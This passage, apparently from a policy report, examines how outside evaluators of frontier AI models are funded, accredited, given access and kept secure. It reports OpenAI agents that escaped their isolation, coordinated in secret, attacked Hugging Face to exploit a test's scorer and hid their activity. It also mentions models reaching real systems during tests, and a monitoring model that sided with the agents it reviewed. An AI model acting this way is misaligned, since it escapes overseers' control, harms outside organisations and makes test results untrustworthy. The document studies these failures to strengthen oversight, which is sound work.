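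Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI handles the problem better. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that something was missing, though not what. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that under several of the November agreements OpenAI approves the members of the assessment team and chooses which staff they may interview. These controls can keep an evaluator from finding problems, even if it is free to publish whatever it finds.

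Some evaluators refuse payment, as METR does by standard policy for independent assessments. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still need money to pay their staff. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a growing field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, similarly said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs "a viable business model".

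Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, one that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. Even the smaller contribution could buy several moderate-assurance audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding. Caroline Siegel-Singh has also endorsed it, and would have governments contribute as well.

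The difficulty is who runs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to administer it, but they would have the developers' own Frontier Model Forum convene the founders and provide the first money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sensibly treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems, because a fund could collect fairly and still give the work to the evaluators its contributors prefer. A fund also would not give evaluators access to a model. Alder could pay its full share and then tell the chosen evaluator that no suitable version was available this quarter.

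The remaining remedy is to use several evaluators. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The signatories asked advanced AI companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also asked companies to admit multiple evaluation groups and give each the same access that their own safety staff have.

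That last request matters because two evaluators can expose each other's leniency only if they study the same question with similar access. OpenAI's four assessors study different subjects, and Mother Jones notes that their time and access also vary widely. If one of them were too generous, the other three probably could not tell. Reuters reports another obstacle. To protect trade secrets, companies and evaluators have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely but would also tie each evaluator more closely to one company.

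Rotating evaluators works against that kind of tie. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends it because people who return to the same company tend to grow familiar with it and less critical. But each new team has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and a field of a few dozen organisations has few replacements.

An outsider can check most of these arrangements on paper:

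| Safeguard | Document | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Conflict register | Shares, past employers and job offers for everyone on the project, with dates and the action taken |
| Editorial control | Contract terms | Who may redact, for what reasons and by what deadline; whether the evaluator may mention the redaction |
| Freedom to publish bad news | Publication policy, dated before the work began | Whether the evaluator publishes every completed project, or decides after it sees the result |
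| Refusal of payment | Funding statement | All income from developers, including free computing, travel and software |
| Pooled funding | The fund's rules and the grant letter | Who chose the evaluator, and whether the developer could veto the choice |
| Several evaluators | Access terms in each contract | Whether the teams had the same model, data and time, and at least one question in common |
| Rotation | Staffing record | How long each person has worked on the same developer |

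If Alder won't let Brookside publish the contract, Brookside can ask to summarise the clauses on access, redaction and payment. It should ask before it signs, while it still has leverage.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

The best-documented example of these problems is METR's review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of AI agents. About 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how the three investigated it.

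Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research and joined them under contract. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. They published on 26 August.

The team agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents were thinking and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six closely matched questions that METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the nature of the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. This was a fair question, since 30% to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way, which pushed agents towards cheating. But the answer could also shift some of the blame from the model to the test, and readers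 can take that into account only because the team disclosed that OpenAI had asked for the question.

OpenAI excluded much larger questions from the team's scope: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned fixes would help. The team's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

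The team had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's systems, so it had to request what it needed. On the first two visits, it worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the team pointed out in a draft that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether the new set was complete, the team drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Evaluators can often check a company's data this way, even though they can seldom choose their own evidence.

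METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and disclosed both facts together. Without this access, three people could not have analysed more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent using stolen credentials had acted maliciously. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but said they might not have noticed if it had. Most conflict-of-interest forms don't cover the use of a developer's model to analyse that developer's conduct. An evaluator that does this should disclose it and repeat part of the work by hand or with another company's model.

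OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms, a broader right than it later agreed with Apollo. OpenAI limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred, so the team paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

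METR's team wrote in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. The team said this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR had an unusually strong reputation and no fee at stake, yet the hope of future access still influenced its report. It would help if other evaluators were as frank about such pressures.

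One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and asked for much more access, like the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. METR says that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also defends narrower reviews as a way to give the public basic facts sooner. That defense seems right, as long as nobody treats the quick review as a substitute for the full one.

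### Who is competent to do the work

Greenblatt, who has studied AI misbehaviour closely, admitted after the review that the field lacks good ways to understand many agents working together. An evaluator with able staff can still lack the methods it needs, and it should say so when it does.

More often the problem is a missing skill. If Alder-3 answers a laboratory question poorly, a virologist can tell, but may not realise that a length limit cut the answer off halfway. An engineer would spot the length limit but might believe a confident but wrong answer about cell cultures. Fathom describes a similar split across the field. Auditors understand evidence, independence and what it means to take responsibility for a written opinion, while AI researchers understand how models fail, and few people have been trained in both.

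No small organisation can cover every subject. According to Jefferson Public Radio, guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology call for experts in areas from cybersecurity to mental health, and for attention to the incentives inside AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators subcontract or form consortia. If Brookside borrows a virologist from a university, it should record what the virologist did, because a famous expert named on the cover may have spent only an hour looking at ten questions.

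Clients find all this hard to judge. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that impressive LinkedIn profiles don't show whether people have "ever really done any of this". A better competence file would list, for each task, who did it, what similar work they had done and who checked it. It might also include a practical test, such as giving a new marker 30 answers that two specialists have already scored and seeing how often the marker's scores match theirs.

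### What formal accreditation would involve

In accreditation, an outside body makes this kind of check. Its assessors, who normally include a specialist in the subject, read the applicant's procedures, watch its staff at work and decide which activities to recognise. They return periodically to check that standards haven't slipped. Brookside's recognition might cover only one procedure for scoring written answers in biology. Three international standards could apply to different parts of the field.

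ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, is the closest match for an organisation that runs capability evaluations. It requires a laboratory to identify risks to its impartiality, set competence requirements for each job, and keep records showing that its staff meet them. The laboratory must also validate any method it has developed, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, and check its results, for example by comparing them with those of other laboratories.

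Most of this would suit Brookside well, but validation would be hard. A chemistry laboratory can check its instrument against a sample with a known concentration of lead, but no supplier sells a model with a certified level of biological ability. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Evaluators could begin by having five of them test the same model on the same tasks and compare results. A large disagreement would show that at least some of their methods needed work. Close agreement would be encouraging, though all five might share the same mistake.

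**ISO/IEC 17020** covers inspection bodies, which examine a product, process or installation and decide whether it meets a requirement, often using professional judgement. This is closer to what Pell & Marsh does when it checks Alder's safeguards against Alder's policy. The 2012 edition also classifies inspection bodies by their independence. A Type A body is independent of the parties involved. A Type B body inspects only for the organisation it belongs to, as a developer's internal team does. A Type C body may help design or supply the kind of thing it inspects, provided that it keeps the two jobs separate. Many AI evaluators sell advice as well as tests, so they would have to explain why they should not be classed as Type C.

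**ISO/IEC 42006** sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* reports that the British Standards Institution promoted the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. According to the article, hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, and many of them also develop AI.

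A management-system certificate is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a company can hold one while running poor tests. Suppose that Alder has a certificate, and that its rules require it to test every model for biological ability, record the result and show it to a senior manager. Alder asks Alder-3 five easy questions with the default prompt, writes down the score and sends it to the manager. A certification body could examine the paperwork and find everything in order, because Alder followed its own rules, even though the score is almost no evidence of what the model can do. ISO/IEC 42006 is a further step removed from the test, since it concerns the quality of the certification body.

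The certificate does have some value, because an auditor of the management system might discover that nobody was responsible for biological risk, or that test results never reached the people who decide on a release. But Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people in the field seldom describe clearly what they are examining. An evaluator that advertises a certificate should therefore name the standard, the issuing body and the exact scope, and say so if the scope doesn't include running model evaluations.

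### Liability and insurance

Accreditation would not settle who pays when an evaluator makes a mistake. If Brookside reports that Alder-3 offers beginners little help, and a beginner later uses the model to hurt people, the victims might sue Alder, Brookside or a company that built a product on the model. Fathom says the question of who would be liable is almost entirely unresolved, and argues that this uncertainty discourages people from becoming evaluators and gives insurers little basis for covering them. Brown would like insurance designed for AI auditors, who now have to rely on general professional policies.

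Evaluators also need protection from the companies they examine. Researchers have called for a legal safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who test models in good faith from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues support one, provided that evaluators follow established good practice and that victims still have somebody to sue. A person harmed by an evaluator's carelessness, for example, should have some way to seek compensation.

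Lawsuits would do little to prevent the worst outcomes. A small non-profit that contributed to a disaster would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm, whether the damage came to one billion dollars or ten. Insurance would cover the harm only up to the policy limit. Insurers might still encourage better evaluations beforehand by refusing to cover evaluators with poor methods. Koivula and Tlaie similarly hope that insurers will offer developers lower premiums after a credible assessment, though they admit that risks which could strike everywhere at once are hard to price.

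For now, the contract has to provide most of the safeguards. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than company accounts. It separates the party responsible for the subject from the party that commissions the check, so a regulator or a common fund could commission an assessment of Alder. The standard also includes a role for the report's intended users, and Brookside's contract should name them. Otherwise, a hospital or an insurer may rely on a report that Brookside wrote only for Alder's engineers.

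### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating agencies

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of accounting firms. Congress created that board after the collapse of Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its accreditation programme would have several tiers and would endorse auditors for particular specialties.

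Such a body would check finished work again, which accreditation often does not do. Its inspectors could take Brookside's file on Alder-3, repeat 20 of the 200 questions and see whether they got the same result. They would need access to the model Brookside had tested, so developers, as well as evaluators, would have to grant them access. The body would also have to find inspectors, and most of the people who could do the job already work for the evaluators or the developers.

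Fathom wants a larger system built around licensed verifiers, similar to one that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023. According to Scholl, who criticises the plan in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government would decide what outcomes count as safe and license private organisations to check for them. Joining would be voluntary and would give developers some protection from lawsuits. Verifiers would compete to improve the science of testing and could lose their licences if they failed to secure the required outcomes. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Fathom argues that private testing has earned public trust before, citing Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark on a toaster shows buyers that an independent body has tested it.

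Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks the verifiers would behave like the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid those agencies to rate bundles of loans, and if an agency was reluctant to give the top grade, the bank could switch to a more lenient one. Government approval of the agencies didn't prevent this, because a strict agency lost customers at once while a lenient one faced no penalty for years. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum that the government requires and to compete on speed and price. Customers may not object, because a company that buys access to an AI model will suffer very little of the harm if someone else uses that model to start an epidemic.

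That last step is the best part of his argument, and it weakens the hope that customers will demand serious audits. The comparison with rating agencies is less exact than he suggests, because some of the best-known AI evaluators are non-profits, and METR doesn't charge for its assessments, so they have no fees to compete for. But Scholl's argument doesn't depend on fees, because a developer that chooses its evaluators can favour lenient ones. The footnote in METR's review shows that concern about future invitations can affect even an unpaid report.

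Scholl is too quick to dismiss the obvious remedy of assigning AI verifiers at random, as reformers suggested assigning rating agencies to banks. He objects that verifiers would then have no reason to improve, but a common fund could assign work at random among qualified verifiers and give more of it to those whose earlier findings had stood up to retesting, so that they compete on accuracy. The scheme would need a trusted body to do the retesting, which strengthens the case for an overseer.

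A more serious weakness of Fathom's proposal is that the threat of losing a licence works only if someone can tell when a verifier has failed. Faults in a toaster show up fairly quickly, but a verifier could wrongly clear ten models for biological risk without a disaster following, and for years its record would look as good as a careful competitor's. Judging verifiers by outcomes therefore works badly for rare catastrophes, and an overseer would have to judge the quality of the tests themselves.

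An overseer would also have to be willing to punish evaluators. Scholl points out that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of only $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The problem is worse in AI evaluation. If only two or three organisations can test a model for biological risk, revoking one licence could delay every release or leave models untested. A larger number of competent evaluators would make it easier to discipline any one of them.

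Part of this dispute is less urgent in California because, under the state's new law on verifiers, a favourable audit no longer gives a developer much protection in court. Developers therefore have less to gain from seeking a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire any verifier. Neither Scholl nor Fathom gives figures on how often AI developers drop an evaluator after a bad report. Evaluators could start collecting this data by keeping a dated list of every project that a developer offered, cut short or did not renew, with the reason given, and showing it to whoever accredits or audits them.

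## Access, security and containment during an evaluation

A competent, independent evaluator will still get a poor result if Alder gives it too little access. Suppose Brookside has only the public version of Alder-3, and the model refuses to answer 60 of the 200 questions. Brookside could use a helpful-only version to find out whether Alder-3 can answer them, but anyone who stole that version could do harm with it. Most kinds of extra access carry this risk, so an evaluator that wants more access also needs stronger security.

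### Model access, information and time

The European code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves the details open. To fill the gap, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time to work.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The developer may also provide a helpful-only version, checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) and a way to turn the filters on and off. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. The evaluator might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, or fine-tune the model (train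 it further) on data of the evaluator's choice. White-box access covers the whole system, including the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt.

Seeing a model's output probabilities helps evaluators because repeated sampling can easily miss rare answers. If Alder-3 gives a 2% probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who asks it 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing that option. An evaluator who can read the probabilities sees the 2% directly. The advantage is smaller for long written answers, because the same advice can be worded in many ways.

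Access to information covers the training data, the released product's set-up, the developer's own evaluations and the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. Minimal disclosure of the developer's evaluations might be a yes-or-no assurance, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Substantial disclosure would add the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure would add the full reports and transcripts. If Alder scored its model at 40% on questions where Brookside got 70%, a description of Alder's method might show that Alder had left the filters on.

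Evaluators rarely get enough time. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week. A year later, according to NPR, SecureBio agreed to spend five business days on OpenAI's Astra and reduced the scope of its work, but then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. In three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious problems, because they usually have no time to design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. However, the results of a longer evaluation may not apply to the released version, because the developer may keep changing the model until then.

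More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. A team with four days could save some time by reading the model's output probabilities instead of sampling repeatedly, but it couldn't make use of a thousand pages of training records. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find from the model's answers alone, even with complete documentation.

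### What each Access Level adds

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator gets to see. The similarly named AI Assurance Levels rate how much confidence an audit can support. More access can reduce both false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, in which an evaluator overstates the model's abilities.

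**AL1** provides black-box access, including helpful-only versions, the chain of thought and control of the filters. The developer also supplies the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), a list of the tools the model can use, and fairly detailed information about the safeguards. This level of access removes many false negatives caused by refusals. Brookside could put its 60 refused questions to the helpful-only version and read the reasoning behind any suspiciously weak answers. It could then repeat the test with the filters on, to avoid presenting what the model can do without safeguards as something any customer could get. Brookside would still miss abilities that its prompts failed to bring out. Its main new security duty would be to control the helpful-only model by limiting who can log in, recording each session, and protecting the model's answers as well as the passwords.

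**AL2** adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model selects its words, and the filters' response to each prompt. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss, and probabilities make a score depend less on luck, which reduces both false positives and false negatives. But fine-tuning can create a false positive. If Brookside trains Alder-3 on specialist biology texts, a higher score may reflect what the model has just learned, which makes the test misleading unless customers can train the model themselves. Brookside would also have more to protect, because the probabilities can reveal parts of the model's design and a record of successful ways past the filters would help an attacker. It should keep any fine-tuned copy on Alder's servers, agree a date for deleting it, and limit access to the records of filter failures to a few people.

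**AL3** provides white-box access, detailed information about the training data and full internal test reports. An evaluator can look inside the network for signs of sandbagging or hidden behaviour that ordinary questioning would not reveal. The developer's transcripts can also expose a false positive, such as an alarming score caused by a marking error. Evidence from inside a network must be interpreted carefully because a model may represent a concept without being able to act on it. This level carries the greatest security risk, since a skilled person might use the access to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. For on-site work they list escorts, staff screening and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries already use.

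Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. They believe developers could provide AL2 now. They are less consistent about time, describing AL1 evaluators as too rushed to design their own tests but giving AL1 the same 20-day minimum that they elsewhere consider long enough to do so. They also call AL1 current best practice, although SecureBio had only four days. Evaluators should therefore report their model access, information and time separately, because a shortage in any one of them would not be visible in a single number.

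### What to have ready before access begins

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls for proof that an assessor can protect sensitive material, and for developers to share only the minimum information necessary. Sharing the minimum is sensible security practice, but if Alder alone decides what is necessary, Brookside can't ask for a record that it doesn't know exists. An index of Alder's relevant files, even without their contents, would help Brookside make a better request.

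An evaluator should first secure its storage by keeping as little as possible on its own machines, encrypting what it does keep, giving each person access only to the files they need, and logging who opens them. Accounts that close automatically protect against the common mistake of forgetting to remove someone's access. Developers have security duties too, because they could learn the test questions from their server logs and train the next model on them. OpenAI offers some assessors "zero-data retention", under which the company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. An evaluator that uses it has to save its own copy, because there may be no other.

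Staff vetting should cover identity, conflicts of interest and experience with sensitive material, and be done before a release is imminent. Brookside could assign different people to competing clients so that nobody carries trade secrets between them, although this may be impossible in a very small organisation. If Alder wants to approve Brookside's team, Brookside should ask for a written reason for any rejection, so that Alder can't use a security check to exclude a critic.

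Confidentiality terms need the closest reading. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, which require an evaluator to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. A helpful-only version may never be released, so the results that best show a model's biological ability could stay confidential even after the ordinary version is on sale. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret.

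As well as limits on redaction, Brookside should ask for permission to publish a summary of results from unreleased versions. It may not get that permission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power".

The evaluator also needs a route for urgent findings. Suppose that late on a Friday Brookside discovers a simple way past the biology filter on a model that Alder has already released. Brookside needs the name of someone at Alder who can act that night, a deputy, and an agreed time after which it may tell a government institute. OpenAI's published excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court requires, but have no exception for an urgent danger. Transluce has a better arrangement for disputes about access or redactions in its pilot at OpenAI. It can take these to company executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee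 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. A way past a biology filter is too urgent to wait for a committee to meet.

A biology evaluator may hold questions that point to sensitive subjects and answers that nobody should circulate, so this material needs its own rules. Before the test starts, a specialist should sort it by how much harm a leak could do and decide who may read each category. Markers can often work on a secure system without taking copies, and most other staff need only the scores. The rules should also cover what happens if a model produces something more hazardous than expected, including who stops the test and who decides whether to keep the answer. Deleting the answer immediately would be safest for the public, but an auditor could then no longer check the finding.

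### Keeping the model inside the test

Containment means preventing a model under test from affecting anything outside it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests. Similar cases at Meta and Google involved the outside evaluator Irregular. A model can do this without trying to escape. If the designers wrongly think that a practice network is closed, an agent told to break into a target may attack a real company while following its instructions.

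OpenAI's agents presented a harder problem when they attacked Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their activity over the summer. OpenAI has since been reviewing what its agents did and notifying organisations whose systems they affected. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company and alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's experience suggests that an evaluator needs to close its network properly and monitor it in a way that the agents can't interfere with.

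Brookside would start by listing every system, account and address that the agent can reach. Someone who didn't build the test would then try to break out of it with a harmless program. Brookside should use invented targets with names that no real organisation uses, and accounts that hold no money and have no authority elsewhere. During the test, a separate machine should record all traffic and cut the connection if the agent contacts an unlisted address. Afterwards, staff should read that record even if the score looks normal, because an agent can do damage while completing its task.

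A tightly closed test can cause a false negative because an agent that normally looks things up online may perform worse without the internet. Brookside might then underestimate what the agent could do when the public uses it. A stored copy of useful web pages would restore some of that ability without giving the agent a live connection. Written biology questions need little containment of this kind because the model can only answer them. The risk grows when Brookside gives the model a browser, an email account or laboratory software.

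The contract should state who controls the network, who monitors it and who notifies an affected organisation. Otherwise, if Brookside builds the test and Alder runs the model, each may assume the other has checked the connection. In its November announcement, OpenAI included a secure on-site environment among its protocols for embedded assessors. Such an environment keeps confidential material in the building and gives one party clear control of the network, but it doesn't guarantee containment, since OpenAI itself was running the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

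### Talking to the developer's staff

Interviews with employees can reveal things that test results don't, such as an engineer's opinion that a test was badly designed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", Boise State Public Radio reported. Employees will speak freely only if they know what they may say and trust that their employer won't punish them for saying it.

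Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

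Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that other employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI's safety leadership to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between them and OpenAI staff.

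OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Its first statement accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quoting the Wall Street Journal). On 9 October its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. The leaders also said that many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations, and that the company was finalising contracts with independent assessors (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

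The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and they can't easily answer an accusation without details. But the dispute would be easier to resolve, and might not have arisen, if both sides had a written record of what each employee was allowed to share. An evaluator should ask for such a record before its first interview. The record should list the subjects staff may discuss, name who can approve exceptions, and state that nobody will be penalized for a conversation within those limits. Brookside should also keep dated notes of its meetings, which could protect both Brookside and Alder's employees.

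OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research restricts interviews. If an employee who isn't on the company's approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told the broadcaster that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. These rules give employees some certainty, but someone who wants to report a problem discreetly could not do so without the company knowing. A better arrangement would let any employee contact the evaluator confidentially about safety, with a separate check for trade secrets before anything is published.

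### What embedded evaluators have obtained

According to Mother Jones, METR proposed in October that its researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised "employee-like access" in September but have since made rather different arrangements.

Anthropic began with Accenture, whose evaluators were to have that level of access. In October, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team the same access. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict of interest. Even with full access, Accenture's findings would not convince a reader who suspected that it wanted to protect its other contract.

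OpenAI had already tried external evaluation on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could consult code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

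The November agreements cover more subjects and allow more openness about restrictions. thezvi quotes much of their scope:

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
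| Goodfire | Faults that appear during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A broader second assessment still depends on agreement about its scope |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, transcripts and safety documents | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

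These arrangements don't fit neatly into the Access Levels. Transluce has mostly black-box access to the models, as at AL1, but it can also read many internal transcripts, access that Charnock and colleagues place at AL3. Goodfire's work on model internals goes further than the outside evaluations they knew of in January. They wrote then that nobody had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. However, Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models, so it provides less independent evidence than the depth of access might suggest.

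Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI employees discuss their work. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most to the safety claims under review. Both accounts can be true, because an assessor can examine one claim thoroughly with well-chosen records but needs wider access to find problems outside the scope. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would be a central task of an audit.

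The agreements do allow assessors to explain what they couldn't examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publish the conditions and limitations of its work essential. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so people outside management will see what the public version leaves out. The two organisations plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

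In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed an AI safety pilot, and researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report would still be useful if Apollo named the evidence it requested but did not receive, because the next evaluator could then make that evidence a condition of starting work.

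## The records an evaluation must leave behind

Evaluators that ask developers for evidence will eventually have to supply their own. Suppose Brookside tested Alder-3 in March and got a score of 70%. When the auditor, Pell & Marsh, comes to check that score in September, Brookside's staff have moved to other projects and Alder has updated the model. Pell & Marsh can check the score only if Brookside kept records while it worked.

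In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, their first joint guidance on this kind of work, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software marks the answers. The software is often another language model, called a grader or judge.

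### What the guidance covers

The Network's guidance leaves out several of the tests that matter most for biological risk. It excludes safeguard tests, uplift studies, expert judgements of whether a model works at a professional level, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes agentic tests, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps, although many of its practices apply to them too. It gives no advice on writing new questions or interpreting results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network's next round of work will pay particular attention to agents.

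The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to fill one of these gaps. On 24 November it published a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, and asked for comments by 22 February. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

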